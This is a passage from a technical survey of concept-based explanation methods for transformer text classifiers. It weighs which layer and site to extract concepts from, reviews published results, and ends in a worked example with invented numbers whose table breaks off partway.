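One test of whether the concepts match human ones used a RoBERTa model trained to predict whether a beer's overall rating was above 3 out of 5. People had marked the passages about appearance, aroma, palate and taste in 994 reviews, and for each aspect the test used the concept that best located those passages. With 20 concepts, the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 47.0, compared with 40.9 for ConRAT, a model designed to give concepts along with its predictions. With 10 concepts, the average was 45.5, compared with 23.8 for ConRAT.

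COCKATIEL's advantage comes mostly from recall. With 20 concepts, it found 58.4% of the marked text, compared with 39.7% for ConRAT, but its precision was lower (40.6% against 43.8%). Picking the best concept for each aspect after seeing the annotations also somewhat inflates the scores. Jourdan and colleagues point out that the test does not measure how important a concept is to the prediction, so a concept could locate "aroma" perfectly without influencing the rating.

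They tested faithfulness on ten sets of 10,000 IMDB film reviews. Deleting concepts in order of Sobol importance changed the output faster than deleting them in random order, and much faster than deleting them in reverse order. This supports the ranking but not the choice of concepts. The Sobol index seems an odd choice at this site, where gradient times input would be exact.

### Clusters of words in context

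Yu and colleagues start from the fact that a word can have several meanings. "Trump" can be a verb, a family name or part of the name of a building. Their method, LACOAT, gives each occurrence of a word its own row, so that different uses can fall into different concepts. It has four steps:

1. Record the activations of words in the training texts, leaving out words that occur fewer than five times and using at most 20 occurrences of each. Include the classification token of every text as if it were a word.
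2. Group the activations at each layer by hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges the two clusters whose merger least increases the variation within clusters. The researchers used 400 clusters for film reviews and 600 for toxic comments.
3. For a new text, use integrated gradients to find the tokens that mattered most to the prediction, and assign each to a cluster with a linear classifier.
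4. Ask a language model to describe what the text has in common with the cluster.

In a RoBERTa sentiment classifier, the concepts this method found changed with depth. For one negative review, the most influential token at layer 0 belonged to a cluster of comparative and superlative adjectives, both positive and negative. At layer 6, the cluster contained negative adjectives and adverbs. At layer 12, the most influential token was the classification token, so its cluster consisted of whole sentences. Yu and colleagues judged the last layer's concepts the most informative about the prediction and used that layer for the rest of the analysis.

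They also measured how often the most influential token fell into a cluster dominated by the model's predicted class. The models have 12 layers, except Llama 2, which has 32.

| Layer (Llama 2 in brackets) | BERT | RoBERTa | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (20) | 31.9% | 99.6% | 70.6% |
| 10 (24) | 99.6% | 99.7% | 75.6% |
| 11 (28) | 99.7% | 99.5% | 71.3% |
| 12 (32) | 99.3% | 99.3% | 71.0% |

BERT changes abruptly between layers 9 and 10, but the last layer has no advantage over the others from layer 10 on. In Llama 2, layer 24 is the best of the four layers. A high score means that the clusters align with the classes, which is not clearly good, because a cluster of assorted positive reviews may explain a positive prediction no better than the word "positive" does.

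Tokens were also harder to assign to the right cluster at the last layer. On held-out tokens from BERT, the linear classifier was right 97% of the time at layer 5, 83% at layer 10 and 68% at layer 12. Yu and colleagues attribute this to activations being closer together near the output. At layer 12, the correct cluster was among the top five 94% of the time, so most mistakes were probably between neighbouring clusters. Still, about a third of tokens would get the wrong explanation at layer 12, the layer they recommend.

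To test faithfulness, the researchers subtracted the average of the most relevant cluster from RoBERTa's final classification token. This changed 44% of sentiment predictions and 46% of toxicity predictions, while subtracting random vectors of the same length changed about 0.1%. On MNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, subtracting the cluster average changed only 9% of predictions. They suspect that the relevant information there is spread over several concepts.

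These effects are large, but random vectors are a weak baseline. If nearly every cluster contains examples from only one class, a cluster's average should lie close to the class average, and subtracting it would disrupt the prediction whatever more specific concept the cluster represents. Subtracting the average of a different cluster from the same class would be a better control.

Four annotators judged explanations for 50 predictions. A majority found the cluster relevant in 48 cases and helpful for understanding the prediction in 44. The language model's description helped in only 17 cases, which included 16 of the 28 correct predictions but only one of the 22 wrong ones.

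### Concepts trained to affect the prediction

NMF and clustering find concepts without using the classifier's prediction. *Explaining Language Model Predictions with High-Impact Concepts* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that this can produce misleading concepts. For example, "hot" often appears in film reviews in the phrase "hot mess", so a method might report a "weather" concept for negative reviews, even though removing it would leave the prediction unchanged.

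Their method, HI-Concept, extends ConceptSHAP. It computes a coefficient for each concept from the dot product between the activation $a$ and the concept vector, setting small values to zero. A small neural network $D$ then rebuilds the activation from the coefficients $u$. With $g$ as the rest of the classifier, the training objective is roughly

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{CE}\big(g(a),\,g(D(u))\big) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} + \frac{\lambda_e}{d}\,\|a - D(u)\|^2 - \lambda_c\,\mathbb{E}_i\,\big|g(D(u)) - g(D(u_{-i}))\big|.$$

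The cross-entropy term, CE, preserves the predictions. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}$ keeps the concepts distinct and close to real examples, and the next term keeps the reconstructed $d$-dimensional activation close to the original. The last term, which is new, rewards concepts whose removal changes the output.

Zhao and colleagues extracted ten concepts from the penultimate layer of each classifier. They measured the average change in the share of correctly reproduced predictions when they removed one concept. For a BERT classifier of news topics (the AG News dataset), the change was 10.5 percentage points for HI-Concept, 3.0 for HI-Concept without the last term of its objective, and 4.4 for ConceptSHAP. For Llama-7B, it was 27.8 points for HI-Concept and 2.8 for ConceptSHAP. However, ConceptSHAP's concepts reproduced only 17% of Llama's predictions before any were removed, so there were few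 correctly reproduced predictions for a removal to disrupt.

A more serious concern is that the objective rewards nearly the same effect that the test measures. Removing a concept could change the output because the classifier relies on that concept, or because $D$ has learned to produce a strange activation whenever a coefficient is missing, whatever the concept represents. Nothing in the objective keeps activations realistic after a removal.

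The insertion test for T5 gives some support to the second explanation. When Zhao and colleagues restored concepts in order of importance, the first five recovered none of T5's predictions, the sixth brought the share to 50%, and the seventh to 99%, though they describe the improvement as gradual. Guessing among four news topics would be right about a quarter of the time, so a score of zero suggests that the incomplete activations made T5 output something other than a topic.

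The human study is more encouraging. People predicted the classifier's output on 100 news texts, first without explanations and then with them. Their accuracy was 72.5% without explanations, 68.5% with ConceptSHAP and 80.5% with HI-Concept. Practice could have raised accuracy on the second pass, but ConceptSHAP users also saw the texts twice and didn't improve.

Zhao and colleagues also tried layers 3, 6, 9 and 12 of BERT. Early layers gave more lexical groups, such as concepts of only nouns or only adjectives. Layer 9 had concepts for government, China and (mostly) adjectives, while layer 12 had sports, technology and politics. They treat layer 12's closer match with the classes as a sign of quality. But sports and technology are almost the names of two AG News classes, so a user might learn more from the layer 9 concepts.

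Le Bail and colleagues tie concepts to the prediction in a different way. ClassifSAE trains an SAE together with a linear classifier, which has to reproduce the language model's predictions using only a small subset of the concepts. The other concepts help to reconstruct the activation during training, and the analyst discards them afterwards. The objective is

$$\mathcal{L} = 0.01\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + 0.01\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}}.$$

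$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}}$ is mainly the reconstruction error, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}$ is the linear classifier's error. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}}$ penalises any concept that is active in more than 10% of texts, because the plain SAE learned many overlapping concepts that were active almost everywhere. The method needs no concept labels, but it uses the model's predicted classes, so it is less unsupervised than NMF.

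For encoders, they used the classification token at the last layer. For decoders, they wanted high-level information about the whole text, so they used the token before the label, in the residual stream after the next-to-last block. This site is one block earlier than the penultimate layer, so a full attention component and MLP still follow it, and the theorems about linear heads don't apply. If a test replaces only this token's activation, the last block can still draw on the other tokens' original activations, which could make the concepts seem more complete than they are.

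The comparison covered five methods on seven models and four datasets, with 20 concepts each. Each cell below gives the average over the datasets for BERT, then for Llama 3.1 8B. The second column averages only over texts in which the removed concept was active.

| Method | Predictions kept after rebuilding | Predictions changed by removing one concept | Similarity of texts that share a concept |
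|---|---|---|---|
| ICA | 99.5% / 93.6% | 2.5% / 3.7% | 0.01 / 0.04 |
| ConceptSHAP | 96.5% / 89.2% | 6.6% / 2.4% | 0.25 / 0.39 |
| HI-Concept | 99.3% / 98.3% | 29.7% / 7.3% | 0.18 / 0.10 |
| Plain SAE | 97.4% / 88.9% | 2.0% / 16.0% | 0.31 / 0.07 |
| ClassifSAE | 97.7% / 96.4% | 9.9% / 17.6% | 0.45 / 0.37 |

HI-Concept has the strongest effect on BERT, but not on Llama. Zhao and colleagues had expected it to help more with larger pretrained models, but here it helped less. On IMDB, removing one of its concepts changed only 0.5% of Llama 3.1's predictions, whereas Zhao and colleagues reported a change of 28.7 points for the older Llama-7B. The two studies used different sites, measures and numbers of concepts, but such a large gap suggests that the method's results depend a lot on the set-up.

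The last column compares texts using a separate language model, and a higher score should mean a more coherent concept. Le Bail and colleagues say that ClassifSAE beat the other methods on this measure for every model and dataset, but in their IMDB results the plain SAE and HI-Concept both scored higher on three of the seven models. The measure also favours concepts that are active in few texts, because texts in a narrow group tend to be more alike, and ClassifSAE penalises concepts that are active too often. ClassifSAE's one clear advantage is speed. Training on Llama took 14 minutes, compared with 84 for HI-Concept, which has to run part of the language model at every step.

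Le Bail and colleagues also trained ClassifSAE separately at every layer of two classifiers, Pythia-1B on AG News and GPT-J on offensive tweets. The share of predictions kept fell steadily towards earlier layers, apart from a dip in the middle of GPT-J. The similarity scores generally improved in the upper layers, but also rose slightly in Pythia's earliest layers and peaked at some middle layers of GPT-J. The fall in predictions kept is hard to interpret because Le Bail and colleagues always used the token before the label. In early layers, that token has received little information about the text, even if the other tokens contain plenty.

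### Concepts that connect two layers

Garg and colleagues object to analysing any single layer, because the residual stream carries the same information from one layer to the next. Their method, CLVQ-VAE, learns concepts that help predict a later layer from an earlier one. It replaces each token's activation at the earlier layer with one of 400 concept vectors, usually the nearest. A six-layer transformer then predicts the later layer's activations from these vectors. Each token has exactly one concept, as in K-means, so the analyst doesn't have to decide which of several weak coefficients to count.

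The transformer receives the original activations from the earlier layer as well as the concepts, so the later activations depend on both. When the researchers removed the original activations from the input, the concepts usually became more alike and less important in their tests.

They used layers 8 to 12 of BERT and RoBERTa, 28 to 32 of Llama-2-7B and 32 to 36 of Qwen2.5-3B, reasoning that general meaning turns into task-specific information there. To test the concepts, they found the most influential token in each text, looked up its concept, and removed that concept's direction from the classification token at the earlier layer (or, in decoders, from the average token). They then measured the accuracy of a probe, a small network trained to predict the class from the unaltered vectors.

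The largest effect was for RoBERTa on film reviews, where the probe's accuracy fell from 87.8% to 5.9%, a relative drop of 93.2%. But a probe with no information would be right about half the time on this two-class task. A probe that is wrong 94% of the time still receives plenty of information about the class, so the removal seems to have reversed the signal instead of erasing it. The single-layer version of the method produced almost the same relative drop (92.8%), so linking layers added very little here.

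Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, CLVQ-VAE caused the largest drop in five, clustering in three, the single-layer version in two, and two kinds of SAE in one each. Removing the text's own concept usually caused a larger drop than removing another concept from the dictionary. Removing another concept is a better control than removing a random direction. All of these results are for the probe, not the classifier itself.

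Garg and colleagues also compared pairs of layers. Each cell shows the probe's accuracy before and after removing the concept at the earlier layer.

| Model and task | Layers 0–4 | Layers 4–8 | Layers 8–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, film reviews | 50% → 51% | 54% → 71% | 88% → 6% |
| RoBERTa, toxic comments | 50% → 50% | 77% → 17% | 91% → 59% |
| RoBERTa, news topics | 25% → 26% | 41% → 36% | 73% → 10% |
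| BERT, film reviews | 50% → 50% | 76% → 76% | 82% → 48% |
| BERT, toxic comments | 49% → 50% | 89% → 82% | 90% → 73% |
| BERT, news topics | 25% → 24% | 81% → 73% | 75% → 71% |

They conclude that early layers contain few concepts relevant to the task and that layers 8 to 12 are consistently the best choice. The first column can't support the claim about early layers. The classification token at layer 0 is the same for every text, so the probe starts at chance and there was nothing to remove. Layers 8 to 12 are also not the best choice in two of the six rows. For toxic comments in RoBERTa, accuracy fell by 60 points with layers 4–8 and 33 with layers 8–12, and for news topics in BERT it fell by 8 and 3 points respectively.

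In one study, 14 people saw only word clouds for 19 film-review sentences and guessed the classifier's prediction for each. They were right 78% of the time with word clouds from CLVQ-VAE and 54% with those from clustering. The sentences included similar numbers of correct and incorrect predictions for each class, so people couldn't score well by guessing the true sentiment. The difference is large, but the study used only 19 sentences from one dataset. It also left out the single-layer version, so it doesn't show whether linking layers made the word clouds clearer.

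### The sites these methods used

| Method | Classifiers | Site | Token | Other layers tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCKATIEL | Fine-tuned RoBERTa | Penultimate layer, after an added ReLU | Classification token | No, fixed in advance |
| LACOAT | Fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-RoBERTa; prompted Llama 2 | Last layer | Every word, plus the classification token | Yes, all layers |
| HI-Concept | Small transformer, BERT, T5, Llama-7B | Penultimate layer | Classification token in BERT | Yes, layers 3, 6, 9 and 12 of BERT |
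| ClassifSAE | BERT, DeBERTa, two Pythia models, GPT-J, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B | Last layer (encoders); residual stream after the next-to-last block (decoders) | Classification token, or the token before the label | Yes, every layer of Pythia-1B and GPT-J |
| CLVQ-VAE | Fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa; prompted Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-3B | From layer 8 to 12, 28 to 32 or 32 to 36 | Every token to learn concepts; classification token or average to test them | Yes, three pairs in BERT and RoBERTa |

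## Whether the penultimate-layer advice holds for language models

The advice to extract concepts at the penultimate layer comes from work on convolutional image classifiers, mostly ResNet50. It relies on four properties of that network. A single linear map turns the penultimate activations into logits, so importance scores can be exact. The activations are never negative, so NMF can factor them. The network averages activations over image positions, so an analyst can show where each concept occurs. Finally, training on class labels makes activations from images of the same class cluster in the layers near the output, so concepts found there tend to relate to the classes.

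Transformer text classifiers share some of these properties. In the table, "prompted decoder" means a language model that classifies text by following instructions, without fine-tuning.

| Property | ResNet50 | Fine-tuned encoder | Fine-tuned decoder | Prompted decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One linear map leads to the class logits | Yes | Yes, after any pooler | Yes, after the final normalisation | Yes, after the final normalisation, for the label words |
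| Activations are never negative | Yes | Usually not | No | No |
| The head's input is an average over positions | Yes | Usually not | No | No |
| Training pulls each class together | Partly | Probably | Probably | Probably not |

### From the last activation to the logits

The 2023 theorems about importance scores need only a linear head. Most text classifiers have one, but it doesn't always come directly after the last block.

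BERT passes the classification token through a layer called the pooler, a linear map followed by tanh, which maps every number into the range from −1 to 1. RoBERTa's classification head contains a similar layer. If an analyst takes "the last layer" to mean the output of the last block, a non-linear step remains between the concepts and the logits. Suppose two concepts each add 2 to the input of the same tanh unit, so that its output is tanh(4), or 0.999. Removing either concept lowers the output to 0.964, so the importance score from occlusion is only 0.035 for each, although removing both would lower the output to 0. The analyst can avoid this problem by taking the activations after the tanh.

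Decoders such as Llama normalise the last activation before the head. Suppose it is (3, 4) and the class weights are (1, 0), so that only the first number counts towards the logit. Llama's normalisation divides by the root mean square, which is 3.54, so the logit is 0.85 (ignoring a learned rescaling). If we delete a concept that supplied the 4, the root mean square falls to 2.12 and the logit rises to 1.41. The concept therefore looks like evidence against the class, even though it is perpendicular to the class weights. Extracting concepts after the normalisation makes the contributions exact again.

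A prompted model has no fixed set of classes, so Poché and colleagues limited Llama-3-8B's vocabulary logits to the class words. This gives a linear head, but its prediction can differ from the model's output. If the logits are 12 for "The", 10 for "sports" and 8 for "business", the restricted classifier predicts "sports", while the model would have output "The".

Importance scores for single class words can also mislead. A concept that means "a label comes next" might add 5 to the logit of every class word. It would rank high for every class, yet removing it wouldn't change which class word has the highest logit. Scoring a concept by its effect on the difference between two class logits avoids this.

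### Activations with both signs

Vision transformers also have negative activations, so the obstacle to NMF is the architecture rather than the kind of data. The alternatives to NMF still work at the penultimate layer. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) applies semi-NMF to MLP activations in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, and the resulting concepts could steer the models' output. But the image experiments that favoured NMF didn't include semi-NMF, so an analyst can't assume it has the same balance of stability and low reconstruction error.

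### One token instead of an average

Most image classifiers built on vision transformers take the head's input from a single class token instead of averaging over positions. *The Explainability Illusion* (2026) points out a consequence for training. If the head takes only the class token from the last block, nothing in the loss depends on what the last block does to the image patches. The patches one block earlier do affect the loss, because the class token draws on them in the last block. For models like this, the paper therefore analyses the output of the next-to-last block, which it calls "the penultimate layer". (Elsewhere the term means the input to the head.)

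The difference may be small in practice. *The Explainability Illusion* also used images with labelled object parts to score how interpretable the patches were at the last block. Every model stayed in the same broad category at both blocks. But that score doesn't measure whether the patches affect the prediction, and patches at the last block can't affect it.

The same reasoning applies to a fine-tuned BERT classifier. In a prompted decoder, however, each token's last-layer activation is used to predict the next word. After "the film was", the activation presumably carries a lot of information about which adjectives could come next. An analyst who extracts concepts from every token at the last layer would therefore get many concepts about likely next words and few about the classification.

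### How training shapes the late layers

Language model pretraining doesn't meet the conditions for neural collapse. The vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, and several can often follow the same context, so the model can't predict every token correctly. Training also doesn't push the model to give all sports stories the same activation, because different stories continue in different ways.

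*Concept Component Analysis* (2026) offers a theory of what the representations contain instead. It assumes that hidden variables such as tense, sentiment and topic generate the text. It then argues that training on next-token prediction leads to activations of approximately this form:

$$a(x) \approx \sum_i A_i \log p(z_i \mid x)$$

Here $z_i$ is one hidden variable, $\log p(z_i \mid x)$ is the vector of log-probabilities of its possible values given the text $x$, and $A_i$ is a matrix that maps this vector into activation space. The paper therefore extracts its concepts from the last hidden layer. If the theory is right, late layers of language models should contain many concepts, which is a better argument for using a late layer than collapse is. However, most of those concepts would be unrelated to a particular classification task. The theory is also an approximation that depends on how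 the text is generated, so it doesn't show that a given model's last layer works this way.

Fine-tuning on class labels should make a language model more like an image classifier. Yu and colleagues' results fit this, since their clusters matched the classes more closely in the fine-tuned models than in the prompted Llama 2. But the clearest comparison of a model before and after fine-tuning comes from vision. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou et al., 2026) trained linear probes at each layer of a pretrained vision model. When the test images differed a lot from the pretraining data, probes on the middle layers were the most accurate. After the model was fine-tuned on the new type of images, accuracy rose steadily towards the final layers.

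In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) used an automatic method based on CLIP to label single neurons in four vision transformers. They matched each of the 768 MLP output neurons in every block with a common English word and kept the more reliable matches. The first block had fewer than 100 different labels, many of them colours (19 neurons in one model were labelled "green"). The last block had roughly twice as many, mostly objects, animals and plants. Fine-tuning the models to recognise bird species or blood cells generally reduced the number of different labels and made them more relevant to the task.

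This result doesn't necessarily contradict Kowal and colleagues' finding that the number of concepts in convolutional networks fell to about two near the output. They counted concepts within one class, while Dorszewski and colleagues counted labels across more than 100,000 varied images. A last layer with a separate neuron for each kind of object, such as elephants or mushrooms, would have many labels even if it represented all elephants the same way. So a growing number of labels doesn't show that distinctions within a class survive.

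### Is the difference due to the architecture?

Vision transformers share their architecture with language models but process images, as convolutional networks do. They have signed activations, and many gather information into one token, so the architecture explains these two differences from the ResNet50. It doesn't seem to explain differences in the best depth.

In their main experiment, Odonnat and colleagues trained over 144,000 linear probes on 15 vision transformers and nine language models. They tested eight sites in each block, including the residual stream, the attention output, and the input, hidden units and output of the MLP. For the vision models, the MLP hidden units were the best site in 65% of the 270 combinations of model and dataset, most often in the final block. For the language models, the best site was almost always the normalised input to the MLP, at 50–70% of the model's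 depth.

The next table shows how much accuracy changed in the language models compared with probing the residual stream after the last block. The baseline accuracies, averaged over 24 classification tasks in 31 languages, were between 55.5% and 61.5%.

| Site probed | Average gain over nine models | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, 60% depth | 0.5 points | −1.1 to 1.3 |
| Normalised MLP input, 60% depth | 2.4 points | 2.0 to 3.5 |
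| Best site for each model | 2.9 points | 2.0 to 4.1 |

Moving to an earlier layer helped very little unless the site within the block changed too. The way the experiment combined tokens is a more likely explanation for this than the site itself. The MLP input is just the residual stream after normalisation, which rescales each token's vector and so can't add information about that token. But the probes used the average over all tokens, and in the raw residual stream, tokens with longer vectors count for more. Normalising them first gives each token a similar weight. If this is the reason, we can't infer much from the result about a classifier whose head takes a single token.

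Averaging may also distort the results for vision. Odonnat and colleagues left out the class token and averaged over the image patches. In a transformer whose head takes only the class token, the loss doesn't constrain those patches after the last block, so the baseline could be unfairly low. The gains fit this explanation. Among models with about 307 million parameters, choosing the best site improved accuracy by 4.4 points for the ordinary supervised vision transformer, and by 1.7 to 2.4 points for DINOv2, DINOv3 and AIMv2. In AIMv2, which has no class token, the final block's MLP hidden units matched the best site on eight of the 18 datasets, compared with none in the supervised transformer. Odonnat and colleagues instead link the larger gains to less pretraining data, which is also plausible.

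AIMv2 learned partly by predicting successive pieces of images, much as a language model predicts successive words, yet its best sites were often in the final block. So neither the transformer architecture nor this style of training is enough to produce language models' preference for middle layers. The data or the tasks could account for the rest. The language tasks covered many topics, languages and domains that the models had never specifically trained on. In the vision models, the advantage of other sites also grew as the images became less like the pretraining data, and more severe image corruption moved the best layer earlier.

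The 60% depth was chosen after the results for the same nine models were known, so the gain from using it on new models is probably somewhat smaller. All of these numbers measure what a probe can detect with the help of labels, not which concepts an unsupervised method would find at each site or whether the model uses those concepts.

### Concepts that form over several layers

Choosing one best layer assumes that a concept has one. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, tested this on 35 language models by measuring how well the residual stream separates two sets of contrasting texts, such as credible and non-credible ones. The separation at layer $\ell$ is the distance between the averages of the two sets, divided by how spread out each set is:

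$$S(\ell) = \frac{\|\bar h_A - \bar h_B\|}{\sqrt{\tfrac12(\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_A + \mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_B)}}$$

Here, $\bar h_A$ and $\bar h_B$ are the average activations at that layer, and $\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma$ is the total variance within a set. Dividing by the spread matters because activation vectors can get longer with depth. If the averages are 6 apart with a spread of 3 at one layer, and 12 apart with a spread of 12 at a later one, the distance doubles but the separation falls from 2 to 1.

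Henry calls the stretch of layers around each peak in $S(\ell)$ a concept allocation zone. Across seven concepts, including sentiment, negation and credibility, the average model had 2.2 zones per concept. In Pythia-1.4B, for example, the separation for the order of events peaked at 17% and again at 50% of the depth. When a concept had two peaks, the vectors at those peaks had an average cosine similarity of only 0.12 to 0.41, depending on the concept. An analyst who labelled both vectors "credibility" would therefore be using one name for two quite different directions.

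The number of zones depends on the settings. The method assigns every layer to a zone and counts peaks as small as 0.5% of the highest separation. At that threshold, GPT-2-XL had ten zones for seven concepts, compared with seven zones, or one per concept, at a threshold of 10%.

The peak is also a poor guide to where a concept has its effect. Henry's prediction that removing a concept would work best in the middle of its zone was wrong. In older models such as GPT-2 and Pythia, removing the concept had much the same effect at any layer after it had formed. The layer mattered more in Qwen and Gemma. It isn't clear why, because the two groups differ in both age and design.

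In a companion study, probes worked better just after a zone than at its peak in 69% of 493 cases. The share fell to 53% in a comparison that controlled for depth, so most of the benefit seems to come from using a deeper layer, whether or not the concept has settled there. This modestly supports using late layers over the layer of highest separation.

Borrowing a depth from another model is risky. The first version of the paper reported that concepts form in a similar order in different models, with a median rank correlation of 0.47. In the revised version, Henry recalculated it as 0.05 for the same seven concepts and withdrew the claim. (A larger analysis with 17 concepts found 0.40, and the result is sensitive to how one picks a concept's main zone.)

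Henry's concepts come from labelled pairs of texts, and the removal experiments mostly measure how separated the two sets of texts remain, not whether the model's answers change. The study is good evidence that a concept can be detected across many layers, in forms that change along the way, but it doesn't show which of those forms a classifier's decision depends on.

### Classifiers that combine several depths

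Instead of choosing a layer, a researcher can train a classifier to use concepts from many layers. Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026), in *Gated Concept Adapters*, attached a small module to each of several transformer layers. Each module turns the token activations into a short list of concept strengths and pools them over the text. The classifier's logit for label $k$ is then

$$o_k = b_k + \sum_{\ell}\sum_j a_{k,\ell}\,c^{(\ell)}_j\,w_{k,j},$$

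where $c^{(\ell)}_j$ is the strength of concept $j$ at layer $\ell$, $w_{k,j}$ is its weight for the label, and $a_{k,\ell}$ is the share of attention that the label gives to that layer. The shares for each label add up to 1. If they stay fixed, every concept at every depth has an exact contribution to the logit, as concepts in an ordinary classifier do only at the penultimate layer. (Deleting a concept can also change the shares, so the actual effect may differ.)

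These concepts aren't unsupervised in the usual sense, because the researchers train them together with the classifier. But the researchers also compared using the final layer with using several layers. The task was to assign up to 28 emotions to short texts, and the score is macro-F1, which gives rare and common emotions equal weight.

| Classifier based on RoBERTa | Layers with concepts | Macro-F1 |
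|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuned classifier | None | 52.3 |
| Concepts and encoder trained together | Final layer | 45.9 |
| Concepts and encoder trained together | Several | 45.9 |
| Concepts added to a frozen, fine-tuned encoder | Several | 50.9 |
| Concepts added to a frozen, pretrained encoder | Several | 38.0 |

Using several layers made no difference to the score when everything trained together, which suggests that the final layer already contained most of what the classifier needed. Early layers could still help explain the classifier, since a classifier can reach the same accuracy in different ways.

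The layer shares are more informative. When the encoder and the concepts were trained together, the layers with the largest shares were early, middle or late, depending on the emotion. With the frozen, fine-tuned encoder, the shares were concentrated in the late layers. The frozen version is the better guide to ordinary text classifiers because its encoder learned the task before concepts were added, while joint training could have moved information to whichever layers the concept modules used. This is evidence for choosing a late layer in a fine-tuned encoder, although the new head may not use the same information as the original one.

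Ranjbar and colleagues also had Qwen, a decoder, fill in missing verbs from its full vocabulary. The final layer accounted for 33% of concept use and the last three of the 12 selected layers for 68%, compared with 8% and 25% if use had been spread evenly across the layers. Longer activation vectors in late layers may have inflated these shares. This model was partly fine-tuned too, so we can't infer from the result what to expect from a prompted classifier.

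### The missing comparison

No published paper or thesis appears to compare both layers and sites for unsupervised concepts in a text classifier. Le Bail and colleagues came closest by testing ClassifSAE layer by layer, but they covered only the residual stream. They also didn't report how much removing a concept changed the predictions at each depth, although they measured this at their main site. They say ClassifSAE's linear classifier works well in deep layers because the classes are well separated there. Early layers could therefore do badly because a linear classifier can't combine their concepts, even if the rest of the language model can.

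Two studies tested unsupervised concepts at several depths of general language models. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a model that writes explanations of SAE concepts and tests it on five layers of Gemma-2-9B. At 90% of the depth, the explanations still scored above 80% at predicting which text activates a concept, but they predicted the concept's effect on the output worse than at any other layer tested. In a classifier with a linear head, by contrast, the effect of a late concept is the easiest to calculate. The difference makes sense because a late concept in a language model can change the probabilities of thousands of words at once, too many for a short description to cover.

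In the semi-NMF experiments, interventions at early layers scored relatively high on making text reflect the intended concept, but tended to score lower once fluency also counted. This suggests that strong interventions at these layers can disrupt the model in other ways, so a large effect there doesn't necessarily mean the concept is good.

An experiment to settle the question would need a classifier with a known reason for some of its decisions. It could work like this:

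1. **Plant a cue.** Add a phrase such as "in stores now" to most of the business stories in a news dataset and fine-tune an encoder and a decoder on it. For a prompted version of the same decoder, put the phrase in the example stories in the prompt. Confirm that adding the phrase to sports stories makes each classifier answer "business".
2. **Extract concepts everywhere.** Apply the same methods, such as semi-NMF and an SAE, at several depths, to the residual stream, attention output and MLP output. Include the input to the head, and repeat each extraction from several starting points.
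3. **Remove each concept.** Measure how many of the altered sports stories go back to "sports". Compare this with removing other concepts from the same dictionary, and with random changes of the same size at the same site.
4. **Ask people to find the cue.** Show them the concepts and see whether they can work out which phrase misled the classifier.

The advice would hold for language models if the input to the head did best on both the third and fourth steps. If it did so only for the fine-tuned models, training would be the likely reason, because the prompted decoder has the same architecture. Removing a concept at the head's input might also correct the predictions even though people can describe that concept only as "business", while they can clearly recognize the phrase in a concept from an earlier layer. The penultimate layer would then be faithful to the last step of the decision but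 not reveal the cause of the mistake. Running the same test on a vision transformer, with a small logo in place of the phrase, would show whether images and text differ when the architecture is the same.

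## Choosing and checking a layer step by step

An experiment like that could show which site is best in general, but an analyst who has to explain a particular classifier today still needs to compare sites on that classifier. The steps below fix the order of the comparison so that the analyst can't keep trying layers until one gives an attractive answer.

1. State the question. Is it about the decision, about what information the network has, or about where the network computes something?
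2. List the candidate sites and write down the rule for choosing between them.
3. Fit the same method with the same number of concepts at every site, from several random starting points.
4. Score every fit on data that played no part in the fitting, and apply the rule.
5. On a third set of data, remove concepts at the chosen site and see how the predictions change.
6. Compare the result with controls.
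7. Report every site, including the ones that lost.

### A worked example with four news topics

The numbers in this example are invented. The classifier is a BERT-style encoder with 12 blocks, fine-tuned to sort articles into world, sport, business and technology. It puts many articles about technology companies under business, and the analyst wants to know why.

Before fitting anything, it is worth checking for trivial problems such as inconsistent class labels. Poché and colleagues describe a scenario in which two data sources number an emotion classifier's classes differently, so its concepts wrongly suggest that it can't separate fear from sadness.

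If the labels are fine, this is a question about the decision, so the chosen site should carry everything the prediction depends on. The other two questions would lead to different comparisons. To find out whether the encoder has certain information, the analyst would look for it in the residual stream at each depth and also in the raw input. If a concept is just as easy to detect in the input, detecting it at a layer reveals little about what the network has computed. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), which searched a game-playing network for human chess concepts, includes such a comparison. To find out where a concept arises, the analyst would also examine the attention outputs.

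The nine candidate sites are the residual stream and the MLP output at blocks 3, 6, 9 and 12, plus the pooled vector that enters the head. Their vectors all have the same width (768 numbers), so using 20 concepts everywhere doesn't favour one site the way it does in a ResNet50, whose blocks widen with depth.

The analyst has 14,000 articles that the classifier never trained on, with equal numbers from each topic, and uses 10,000 for fitting, 2,000 for selection and 2,000 for the final test. At blocks 3, 6 and 9, the fitting data are 10,000 activations sampled from all tokens. At block 12, they are the classification token's activations, one per article, because no other token affects the output after that block. The pooled vector also gives one row per article.

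The analyst uses semi-NMF because the activations include both positive and negative values. Fitting it from three random starting points at each of nine sites makes 27 fits, and the INTERPRETO library can run each one in a few lines of code. Poché and colleagues give example code that extracts 20 semi-NMF concepts from 100 news articles at a single layer. The analyst would loop that code over the sites and starting points.

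### Scoring the nine sites

Each row below averages three fits, scored on the 2,000 selection articles.

| Site | Variance explained | Predictions kept, rebuilt activations | Predictions kept, average activation | Concepts found from all three starts | Concepts that restate a class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, block 3 | 0.91 | 58% | 25% | 17 | 0 |
| Residual stream, block 6 | 0.74 | 83% | 25% | 16 | 1 |
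| Residual stream, block 9 | 0.70 | 96% | 25% | 16 | 3 |
| Residual stream, block 12 | 0.82 | 98% | 25% | 15 | 12 |
| MLP output, block 3 | 0.66 | 98% | 97% | 12 | 0 |
| MLP output, block 6 | 0.52 | 97% | 95% | 11 | 0 |
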